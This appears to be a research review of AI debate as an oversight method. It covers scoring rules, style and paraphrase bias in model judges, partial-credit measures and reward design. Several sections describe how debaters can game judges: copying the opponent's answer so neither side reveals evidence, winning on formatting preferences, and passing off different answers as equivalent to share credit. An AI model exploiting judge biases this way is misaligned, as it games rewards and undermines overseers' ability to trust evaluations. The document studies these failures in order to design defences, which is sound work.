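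The researchers compared three scoring rules. The table shows results for two-turn MNIST debates in which the judge saw the cells but not the classes the debaters had named. In it, *p*(first) and *p*(second) are the judge's probabilities for the two debaters' classes after the reveal.

| Rule | When the second debater names a class | First debater's payoff | Judge accuracy | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
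|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | never | *p*(first) | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Symmetric | before the reveal | *p*(first) − *p*(second) | 58.4% | 93.8% |
| Commit-last | after the reveal | *p*(first) − *p*(second) | 87.8% | 88.1% |

Judge accuracy is how often the class the judge considers most probable is the true one. The accuracy of the chosen answer is how often the first debater named the true class. The accuracy of the chosen answer matters more in training, since only the answer is kept at deployment.

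The symmetric rule was meant to stop the second debater from criticising without offering an alternative. But suppose the first debater names 7, and the revealed cells will probably lead the judge to give 7 a probability of 60% and 1 a probability of 30%. If the second debater names 1, it loses by 0.3. If it also names 7, its payoff is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, whatever cells the two reveal. Neither debater then has a reason to show the judge anything useful. The judge scored 58.4%, no better than the 60.6% that a judge scored on four random cells.

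The chosen answers were still the most accurate of the three, probably because of the threat of a rival answer. If the first debater named an unlikely digit, the second could name a likelier one and reveal cells that supported it, so the first had to pick a digit that would hold up against most evidence.

Under the researchers' proposed commit-last rule, copying the other debater's answer no longer fixes the payoff in advance. If 7 is still the judge's top class after the reveal, the second debater names 7 and gets zero. If 1 now leads 7 by 50% to 40%, the second debater names 1 and wins by 0.1. Until the last cell appears, the first debater wants 7 to stay ahead and the second wants another class to pass it.

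The case for this rule is weaker when the judge can see the debaters' classes, as it would in practice. All three rules then scored between 93.3% and 94.1% on both measures, and consultancy scored 94.4%. The judge had mostly learned to accept the first debater's class. The rule also gives one side the last move, which Wells and colleagues' critic had learned to exploit. It is an open question whether the rule would help in debates conducted in words.

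### Two ways to profit from a paraphrase

Copying earns a reward of exactly zero only because each digit has one name. If two debaters give answers A and B about Challenger that identify the same cause, the judge might still put 60% on A being right and 55% on B. The 0.05 difference comes from wording and detail, yet it decides who earns the reward.

A debater can therefore gain by presenting the opponent's equivalent answer as a different one and winning on style. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the debaters agreed on 75, and exactly one of them was right on 20. If the judge has to name a winner every time, 75 of the 100 rewards depend on presentation and at most 20 on who was right. If the judge's preferences in wording were random, this would only slow training down. A consistent preference, such as for longer answers, is worse because the debaters can learn to satisfy it.

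The opposite exploit is to pass off a different answer as the same one and share the credit. This helps a debater who expects less from an open dispute than from a tie. Suppose a win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The debater who blamed the left booster in answer C might have a 20% chance of beating A, for an expected reward of 0.2. If it can convince the judge half the time that both answers simply blame a cold seal, its expected reward rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. Its opponent's falls from 0.8 to 0.65, which gives the opponent a good reason to point out the difference. The opponent loses that incentive if the rules reward both sides for agreeing.

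### How much wording moves a verdict

The first exploit works better the more consistently judges prefer some presentations to others. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of responses with the same content, so the right verdict was always a tie. In some pairs, one response used markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. Soumik scored each judge by the share of these pairs in which it preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred plain prose, so a neutral judge scores 0 and one that always prefers markdown scores 1. Four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10.

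People shared this preference much less strongly. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Padding a response with filler also affected the judges' choices, but the direction varied by judge. Llama 3.3 clearly preferred the padded version, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. A debater would therefore have to learn its particular judge's preferences, which training against a fixed judge allows.

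Changes in wording, as well as formatting, can affect how models judge responses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which are trained to score responses and supply the reward for training other models. After a language model paraphrased the prompt and both responses in each test pair, a standard reward model picked the better response about 5 to 12 percentage points less often, depending on the kind of task. On mathematics problems, swapping the final-answer formats of the right and wrong solutions could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

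In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), language models rewrote consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and incomes, under instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Changing the facts had an effect 49 to 387 times as large as the largest average gap between styles. That is reassuring about disputes in which the facts differ, but when two debaters paraphrase each other, there is no factual difference to outweigh the effect of style.

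Rewording has little effect on some judgments. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), model judges had to find the step at which a piece of work went wrong. GPT-4.1 found it in 174 of 285 cases with the original wording and 178 after a paraphrase of the faulty step, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 167 and 168. Locating a definite error probably depends less on taste than choosing between two acceptable answers. Some of the instability also comes from the judge's instructions rather than the answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rewording their instructions made their verdicts less consistent on almost every task.

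### Whether judges call a tie

Judges could remove the reward for style by declaring a tie when two answers are equally good. But in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared pairs of chatbot responses to single-turn questions and called a tie for only 4.25% of the pairs. The evaluation found that it struggled to recognise ties, including those where both responses were poor.

Scoring each answer separately produces many more ties, often because a coarse scale hides real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gave identical scores to about 67% of response pairs. When it directly compared the responses in 3,662 tied pairs for which the reference standard had a preference, it chose one 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference standard in 78.5% of cases. In *IdeaReward* (2026), judges restricted to whole-number ratings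 of research ideas often tied on more than 40% to 60% of pairs, while reward models that gave decimal scores tied far less.

A developer can thus raise or lower the number of ties by changing the scale. This makes a tie weak evidence of whether two answers are equivalent. Judges recognize equivalence better when the answers match nearly completely. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) gave judges the same answer in English and Chinese, and they called most of these comparisons ties. But translating whole comparisons from English to Chinese changed about one in nine of the DeepSeek and Gemini judges' verdicts.

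*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a more useful test for questions with several correct answers. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. If two correct answers score 8.1 and 7.6 and a wrong one scores 5.0, the spread is 0.5 and the gap is 2.6. A debater facing such a judge would gain much more from replacing a wrong answer with a correct one than from polishing a correct answer, but it would still gain something from polishing when both sides were already right.

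### Checking for agreement before the debate

The most direct defence is to apply one of the equivalence tests described earlier before the debate begins, and to hold the debate only if the answers differ. This avoids pointless debates and stops rewarding style when the debaters agree. But if the test wrongly treats equivalent answers as different, the debaters still compete on style, and if it wrongly treats different answers as equivalent, it cancels a real dispute and the debaters share the credit. A test that misjudges few ordinary pairs of answers may also do much worse once training has rewarded debaters for finding the pairs it gets wrong.

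The image-debate study raises a similar objection to forcing debaters to choose different answers. It identifies no concrete way to measure whether two answers to a general question really differ, and it warns that building a similarity measure into training could have unexpected effects. It favors letting debaters agree. A less strict version of the check would let either debater contest a ruling of agreement by naming a difference that matters to the question. The debater with the stronger answer would have an incentive to do so, as A's author does against C.

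In the example with 100 questions, the debaters share 15 wrong answers, and skipping the debate removes any chance of exposing them, even if the test is perfect.

### Ties and permitted agreement

Another option is to hold the debate and let the judge declare a tie. One common rule is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers, and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. This catches a wavering judge but does little about style bias, because a judge that prefers markdown will prefer it in both positions. In Soumik's tests, the rule changed the preference for markdown by no more than 0.06. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better, it also turned correct verdicts into ties, and accuracy fell for all five judges, by up to 11 percentage points. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the style bias more, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and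 from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but left a large bias that debaters could exploit.

The value of a tie also matters, because half credit gives a debater that expects to lose a reason to seek one. Elasky and colleagues outline a different scheme for proposer–critic debate, in which the critic may agree with the proposer. The two sides gain or lose reward only when they disagree, except that both receive a penalty if they agree on a wrong answer. Easy agreement therefore no longer brings a reward. But applying the penalty requires someone to know that the shared answer is wrong, and the judge often won't know this on the questions that debate is meant for.

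### Rewriting both answers in one style

If style is the problem, a third model could rewrite both answers in the same plain prose before the judge sees them. Priest tested this on 500 of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini had slightly favored complaints written in styles associated with more education and higher status. Rewriting all the complaints in one neutral style reduced those gaps by 94% and 87%, and the system remained almost as sensitive to the facts. For Jev, another system, the rewriting reversed two of the gaps. It did not make either system's individual decisions more stable, presumably because a neutral rewrite is just another paraphrase.

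For debate, this is a partial success. Debaters can learn to exploit a consistent preference, and the rewriting removed most of it in one system but created a new one in the other. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that restyling responses weakened but did not eliminate model judges' preference for answers from their own model. This is relevant if the judge and the debaters come from the same model family.

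The main drawback is that the rewriter may change what an answer claims. Two AI auditors checked a sample of Priest's neutral rewrites for changes that could affect the decision. Between them, they flagged 6.5% of the texts, but both flagged only 0.2%, so the true rate is uncertain. The changes that auditors flagged in the earlier style rewrites often concerned amounts, responsibility or how certain the writer was, any of which could decide a debate. For example, if a rewriter dropped "possibly" from answer D about Challenger, it would commit the debater to a claim that the debater had hedged.

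Developers could instead train the judge to ignore paraphrase. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The loss of accuracy under paraphrase shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 percentage points on ordinary chat, but it barely changed on harder chat and grew slightly on reasoning tasks, from 4.9 to 5.5. Accuracy on unparaphrased pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

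### When a critic helps a weak judge

When a critic challenges a single answer instead of defending a rival one, neither paraphrase exploit can arise between the debaters, but the critic is useful only if it helps the judge decide whether that answer is right. Elasky and colleagues measured when it does, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, three on programming problems and two on visual puzzles. They did not train any of the models.

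They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. Like Scott's π, macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. A judge that always agreed with the consultant was right 60.8% of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings, although one of those gains fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no benefit. Where the critic helped, the judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is valuable in training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant that argued for its own answer did not give the same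 benefit.

Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one failed pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy. With a critic present, this fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge summarised the arguments instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. After a later update added mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found gains in five of eight pairings.

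The update also shows how much a judge can depend on its critic. In the strongest Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err more on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's verdict without checking it. This did limited harm in their experiments because the critic was free to agree and was not rewarded for misleading anyone. Wells and colleagues rewarded their critic for rejections, so a judge that deferred to it in the same way would have rejected correct answers.

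It may be possible to keep the critic without that incentive. In the programming and puzzle experiments, a single opening critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, which suggests that an untrained critic may be enough. But the main test covered only 28 questions, and sampling noise could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

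## Measuring how much of an answer is right

A critic may show the judge that an answer contains a mistake, but the judge still has to decide how much the mistake matters. Answer C about Challenger names the wrong booster, while answer D is vaguer. People would call both "partly right" but mean different things by it.

### Three meanings of "partly right"

An answer can be partly right because it rules out some wrong possibilities and leaves others open. Groenendijk and Stokhof call this a partial answer. If D is true, the fault was not in a wing or the crew cabin, but it could still have been in a main engine or either booster. C is not partial in this sense, because the only possibility it leaves open is wrong.

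An answer can also be partly right because some of its parts are true. C has three parts: a seal failed, the seal was in the left booster, and the cold was to blame. Only the second is false. D has no false parts if "propulsion system" includes the boosters, so it is wholly true in this sense. The philosophers Lloyd Humberstone, Stephen Yablo and Kit Fine have tried to make this idea exact. In Yablo's version, quoted in a review in 3:AM Magazine, you get something right if your claim has "wholly true parts".

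It is hard to say what counts as part of a claim. *Partial Truth* (Plebani, 2018) discusses two principles that seem harmless but together make every false claim partly true. The first is that a statement of the form "X and Y" is partly true if X is true. The second is that if one of two logically equivalent statements is partly true, so is the other. Take the false claim "a main engine failed". It is logically equivalent to "a main engine failed or it was cold, and a main engine failed or it was not cold". The first half of that statement is true because it was cold, so by the two principles the claim about the engine is partly true. Yablo avoids this result by denying that everything a claim implies is part of it. "A main engine failed" implies "a main engine failed or it was cold", but a debater who makes the first claim should get no credit because the second is true.

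Finally, an answer can be false but near the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets, which is eight. "Nine" is false but much closer than "nine billion". It is arguably also closer to the whole truth than the true statement that the number is not nine. C is near the truth because an investigator who believed it would at least look at booster seals.

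Karl Popper wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity, even if untrue, is closer to the truth than Newton's (quoted in Johansson, 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*). He defined one theory as closer to the truth than another if it implies everything true that the other does and more, without implying any new falsehoods, or if it drops some falsehoods without losing any truths.

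In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Suppose someone improves C by adding that the rubber had stiffened. The new answer implies a new truth, but also a new falsehood, namely that a seal in the left booster failed and the rubber had stiffened. Similarly, removing a falsehood always removes some truth.

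Tichý proposed measuring likeness directly, by listing the basic features of the situation and counting how many the answer gets wrong. Graham Oddie later developed this approach. If an answer leaves several situations open, its score is the average number of errors across them. Suppose the features are whether a seal or something else failed, whether the fault was in the right or left booster, and whether the cold or something else caused it. C describes one situation with one error, so its distance from the truth is 1. If we read D generously, as saying that a seal failed, it leaves four situations open, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, so its average is also 1. Saying nothing leaves all eight situations open and scores 1.5.

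That tie depends on averaging the distances. Ilkka Niiniluoto instead takes the mean of the smallest distance and the sum of all the distances, which penalises vagueness more. C still scores 1, but D scores (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Schurz and Weingartner object that there seems to be no objective way to choose between such measures, so the judge must decide how to weigh missing details against wrong ones.

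### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Most graders who give partial credit split the answer into single claims, mark each one for correctness and combine the marks. Precision and recall, which the earlier comparison of answers applied to shared words, can also be applied to claims. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the required facts that the answer gets right.

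Let the required facts be that a seal failed, that it was in the right booster and that the cold caused the failure.

| Answer | Correct | Wrong | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |

This again relies on a generous reading of D as a single true claim that a seal failed. A stricter judge would say that "possibly a seal" does not claim that a seal failed, and would give D a score of 0.

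Precision alone puts D level with A and ahead of C. Leaving out a fact doesn't lower precision, so a system rewarded for precision alone would do best to delete every claim it was unsure of. Recall alone doesn't penalize adding wrong claims to a complete answer. F1 balances the two. *XQDT* (2026), which presents a method for checking a text against the data it should report, points out that a missing fact lowers only recall, while a fact stated wrongly lowers both.

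Under that method, an extra claim also lowers precision. B contains the three required facts and adds that the rubber stiffened and that hot gas burned through. Its precision is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.75, well below A's, even though both additions are true and useful. *Beyond Precision* (2026) counts a claim towards precision if outside evidence supports it, which would raise B's score to 1. This is a fairer way to score B, but it requires somebody to check the extra claims.

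Recall is harder to measure because doing so requires a list of what the answer should contain. For open questions, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a complete list infeasible and uses a target number of facts, *K*, instead. Recall is then the number of supported facts divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. With *K* set to 3, an answer that correctly gave Challenger's launch date, launch site and crew size would get a recall of 1 without mentioning the cause of the accident. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids this problem by studying tasks that supply the full list of claims to include.

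*Beyond Precision* builds its list from documents retrieved for the question and argues for weighting facts by importance. If the choice of booster counts half as much as each of the other two facts, C's recall rises from 0.67 to 0.8 (2/2.5) and D's from 0.33 to 0.4 (1/2.5).

All these scores depend on how the grader divides the answer. C earned two of its three marks because the grader separated "a seal failed" from "it was in the left booster". Another grader might extract the claims "a seal in the left booster failed" and "cold made the left booster's seal fail". Both are false, so C's F1 would drop to 0. Smaller claims are easier to check, but they lose context that larger claims keep. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, concludes that neither extreme is ideal.

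### Miller's objection to counting errors

David Miller's objection to Tichý's measure makes it doubtful that any division of an answer, however careful, gives the correct count. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" contains one error, and "cold, dry, still" contains three.

Miller redescribes the weather using two new terms. The weather is "Minnesotan" when it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" when it is either both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is hot, rainy and windy, and vice versa, so the two vocabularies carry the same information.

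| Weather | Errors | Same weather redescribed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The better forecast has become the worse one. Miller defined "Minnesotan" from "hot" and "rainy", but "rainy" can equally be defined from "hot" and "Minnesotan", since it is rainy exactly when those two are both true or both false. Logic alone therefore gives no reason to call "Minnesotan" the contrived term and start from "hot" and "rainy" instead.

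The same thing happens with ordinary terms. Suppose a power cut began on Monday and ended on Wednesday. One debater says it ran from Tuesday to Thursday, and the other says it ran from Tuesday to Wednesday. A judge who checks the start and end finds two errors in the first answer and one in the second. A judge who checks the start and duration finds one error in the first answer, because two days is the correct duration, and two in the second. Both checklists are reasonable and contain the same information. Each debater would gain by persuading the judge to use the checklist that favors its answer.

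One reply to Miller is that some concepts are privileged because they pick out real features of the world, and that we can learn which ones from mature science. An objection discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that we can't estimate how close an answer is to the truth if we don't yet know which concepts are privileged. The reply also doesn't help with the power cut example, where start, end and duration are all respectable concepts. Tichý gave a more radical reply, that the two weather vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities, because part of what makes something a possibility is which other possibilities lie next to it. This removes the contradiction, but when two people use different terms, it leaves a debate judge without the common measure needed to decide who is closer to the truth.

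A more practical reply is to agree on the list of claims before anyone sees the answers. This stops debaters from choosing how to divide an answer into claims afterwards, and the purpose of the question can often settle the choice. A customer claiming compensation for each day without power cares about duration, while an engineer looking for the cause cares about the start. But an agreed list can still be a bad one. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares checklists (rubrics) on a set of reports about planted weaknesses. Between about 4% and 96% of the correct reports passed, depending on what the checklist required. Changing the judge mostly moved the result by only a few points. One AI-written checklist improved after the model that wrote it was given 36 labelled reports, which showed, among other things, that advice on fixing the weaknesses was optional.

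Checklist items can also be weighted. If the checklist for the power cut includes start, end and duration, each answer has two errors, so which one scores higher depends on the weights. If duration counts double, the first answer scores higher. People can get weights wrong too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of which items were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the less essential items tended to have higher weights.

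### When one error spoils the rest

Weighting still treats errors as additive, which is often wrong for mathematical proofs. A ten-step proof with one false step has a precision of 90%, but that step may invalidate the whole proof.

Competition graders combine points with caps on the total score. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It awards 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps, for a total of 7. A flawed proof of the final lemma caps the score at 5, and a solution that stops after the second step gets at most 3. A student who lost only one point, for a flaw in the proof of the lemma, would therefore receive 5 instead of 6.

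Other schemes leave out the middle of the scale. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) uses only the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7. Three experts mark each olympiad proof, and the lowest score counts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counts only a full 7 as correct in its main results, and accepting 6 as well changes the measured accuracy of most graders.

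Whether an error spoils an answer can also depend on what the answer is used for. C would be good enough for an engineer deciding whether to redesign the seals on both boosters, but useless for a salvage crew that could raise only one booster.

Model judges have trouble with requirements that they must not trade off against others. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. One response used the right format but invented the player, and the other broke both requirements. The judge noted that both had failed the requirement about the player, then chose the first because it met four items out of five. The choice may well have been right, but counting items this way would also pass a proof with a false step.

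### How well models give partial credit

Proof grading is one of the few areas where researchers have compared models' partial credit with experts' in detail, including when the grader is weaker than the proof's author or has no solution to consult. Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs that three strong models of the time had written for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six models then graded the proofs with different amounts of help, and the table shows three of them.

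| Grader | Average error with solution and marking scheme | Average error with neither | Average overscoring with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.68 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 2.84 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.61 |

GPT-4o is the grader most like a judge in oversight, because it was weaker than all three models that wrote the proofs. Without help, its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 3 points out of 7, mostly because it scored too high. Even o3, when it had neither the solution nor the marking scheme, gave about 1.7 points too many to proofs that deserved 0 to 2. Ma and colleagues think such a grader cannot measure how much progress a proof has made. Its scores would make a poor reward, because they are most inflated for the weakest proofs.

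Even with this help, the best grader sometimes rewarded solutions for following the structure of the marking scheme or using sophisticated methods, although their central claims were false. It also mistook fatal errors for small gaps in justification. Both mistakes appeared in a sample of 50 proofs on which the grader's runs had differed from the experts' scores.

Partial credit still helped o3 pick better proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 had to pick the best of 16 proofs. Its picks averaged 4.14 points when it scored the proofs from 0 to 7 using the solution and marking scheme, and 2.48 when it only labelled them correct or incorrect. Experts' picks averaged 4.62.

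Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made the test harder by planting errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. None of the 14 models reached 0.70 in the standard tests, even when given the solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. The set contains only 48 solutions, so small differences mean little, but the drop without the solution and marking scheme agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding.

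Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the help. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. So a good checklist may not help a judge that is too weak to apply it.

They also tried a method that somewhat resembles debate. A model writes a justification for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then acts as the judge and rates how fair each justification is, spending more attempts on the promising grades. Compared with a majority vote over 16 gradings with an existing prompt, agreement with the experts rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution because the judge rates the justifications against it.

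For shorter answers, a reference answer may be enough for a weak grader. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had inexpensive models mark answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations. On twelve questions, reliability, the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without either, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve, but on questions that required the official answer, the score differences between answers shrank to about a third.

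Lin used no human markers, so the result concerns consistency more than accuracy. It also seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that every grader gained more from the marking scheme than from the reference solution, probably because the tasks differ. The official answer to a short exam question is almost a checklist, whereas a reference proof shows only one route, with no indication of how many marks half of it should get.

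Graders can be too harsh as well as too generous. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) found that models sometimes marked students' discrete mathematics exams too harshly, and that telling them to give partial credit liberally reduced the average error for every model family. The same instruction would presumably have made Ma and colleagues' graders worse. Developers need some expert marks to know which way to correct a grader.

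Finer scales also introduce errors. Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, report that a model agreed well with experts when marking short science answers right or wrong, but agreed less well as the rubric gained more levels. Its scores also changed when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, so using a rubric doesn't remove the problem of paraphrase.

### Who writes the checklist

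The three required facts about Challenger make a good checklist, but writing them down requires knowing the answer, which the judge in oversight usually doesn't. Ospanov and colleagues call writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution an open problem. Ma and colleagues had a model write marking schemes, and experts approved their quality about 85% of the time, but even these schemes relied on known solutions.

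A model could write the checklist from the question alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about coding, science, safety and general conversation. They chose many pairs in which the worse response looked better, for example because it was longer. People wrote checklists from the requests without seeing the responses. Each judge then chose the better response with no checklist, with its own checklist, or with the human one.

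| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Generating more checklists or revising them did not close the gap. The best automatic method recovered 54% of the human-written items, and with every method more than half of the model-written items matched nothing on the human list. In one example, a user asked how much 120,000 would earn in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human checklist required the response to notice the missing rate, but the model's checklist tested the arithmetic, so a response that made up a rate of 3% scored higher on it.

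The human result is encouraging because the checklist writers worked from the request alone. A person may know what a good answer must do without being able to write one. But an ordinary expert could understand and answer most of these requests, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain on questions too hard for the checklist writer.

Agreement among judges cannot show that a checklist is good. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased model judges' agreement with one another but not with people. *SoK* (2026), a review of the grading of legal exams, recommends testing separately whether a rubric measures the right thing and whether the judge applies it correctly. It also recommends treating the expert's list as one of several possible references, since a generated list that differs from it may still be valid.

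A judge who doesn't know the answer can still list the details it should include. For Challenger, these might be which part failed, where it was and why it failed. The list follows from the question, so the judge can settle it before the debate. With it, the judge can see that D omits two of these details, but not that C gets one of those two wrong. An opponent has a reason to point out that kind of error.

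The judge can also estimate an answer's expected distance from the truth by averaging its distance from each possible truth, weighted by how probable the judge thinks that truth is. Suppose the judge is sure that a seal failed in the cold and puts 80% probability on the right booster and 20% on the left. A's expected distance is then 0.2 and C's is 0.8. A debater who persuaded the judge to reverse those probabilities would also reverse the scores.

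## Turning a judgment into a verdict and a reward

After deciding how good two answers are, a judge expresses that judgment as a verdict, which training then converts into a numerical reward for each debater. The same judgment can lead to very different rewards, depending on the form of the verdict.

### Five forms of verdict

The judge can rule an answer right or wrong, name the better of two answers, score each answer, or state the probability that an answer is right. Developers can also ask a model judge the same right-or-wrong question several times and use the share of "right" verdicts.

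Scores, probabilities and vote shares can all run from 0 to 1, but they mean different things. A score of 0.67 for answer C about Challenger means two of its three facts are right. A probability of 0.67 would mean the judge gives C a 67% chance of being entirely right. A vote share of 0.67 would mean the judge accepts C two times out of three. A judge that correctly treats the left booster as sound would reject C every time, so the probability and vote share would both be 0, while the score would still be 0.67.

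Suppose a careful judge thinks the first debater's answer deserves 0.9. The second debater's answer deserves 0.8 in one debate and 0.1 in another.

| Deserved scores | Rewards if the winner takes all | Rewards if each debater gets the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 and −0.8 |

Under the winner-takes-all rule, the second debater gains nothing by improving its answer from 0.1 to 0.8, because it still loses to the first debater's 0.9, but improving from 0.89 to 0.91 would earn it the whole reward. A system trained this way learns to be slightly better than its opponent, and a judge's taste in style matters most when the differences are slight. Under the difference rule, improving from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the second debater's loss from 0.8 to 0.1, so the system learns to fix large faults first.

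Noise in the judge's scores makes the two rules differ less. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge misranks the 0.9 and 0.8 answers about 24% of the time, but almost never misranks 0.9 and 0.1. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the better answer then gets an average reward of 0.76 in the close debate and almost 1 in the other, so even this rule gives some information about the size of the gap if training includes enough debates. The difference rule still gives average rewards of 0.1 and 0.8, but the noise in any one close debate is larger than the average reward.

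A consistent bias doesn't average out. If the judge adds 0.15 for the second debater's formatting, an answer that deserves 0.8 gets 0.95. The debater then takes the entire reward under the winner-take-all rule and gains 0.05 under the difference rule. The difference rule limits the effect of the bias in that debate, but it also adds 0.15 to the debater's reward in every other debate, including those where the bias doesn't change the winner.

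### Asking which answer is better

When a judge must rule an answer right or wrong, the debate can stall over definitions. Whether answer D about Challenger is true depends on whether "propulsion system" includes the boosters, and two debaters could spend all their turns on that. A judge who only has to say which answer is better can prefer A to D without settling the definition.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debate rules they built on this kind of comparison at OpenAI in late 2019. People played the debaters and argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

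In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other adds an objection. The judge decides whether the claim with the objection attached is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. In one example, the first debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the second objects that there are eight. They break the count into parts and pursue one disagreement, over whether there are five primes up to 10 or four. They then narrow it to whether there are two primes from 6 to 10 or one. The judge can see that 7 is the only one, so the objector wins that round and therefore the whole debate.

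A debater can also concede an objection, which then becomes part of its own argument. This lets the rules handle incomplete answers. A's author could accept that the joint's design was faulty and still defend A, but C's author could not accept that the seal was in the right booster without abandoning C. But if a debater contests an objection, the result is all or nothing. An author who is right on nine points out of ten loses if the last round is about the tenth, even if the error is trivial, because correcting it still makes the claim more accurate.

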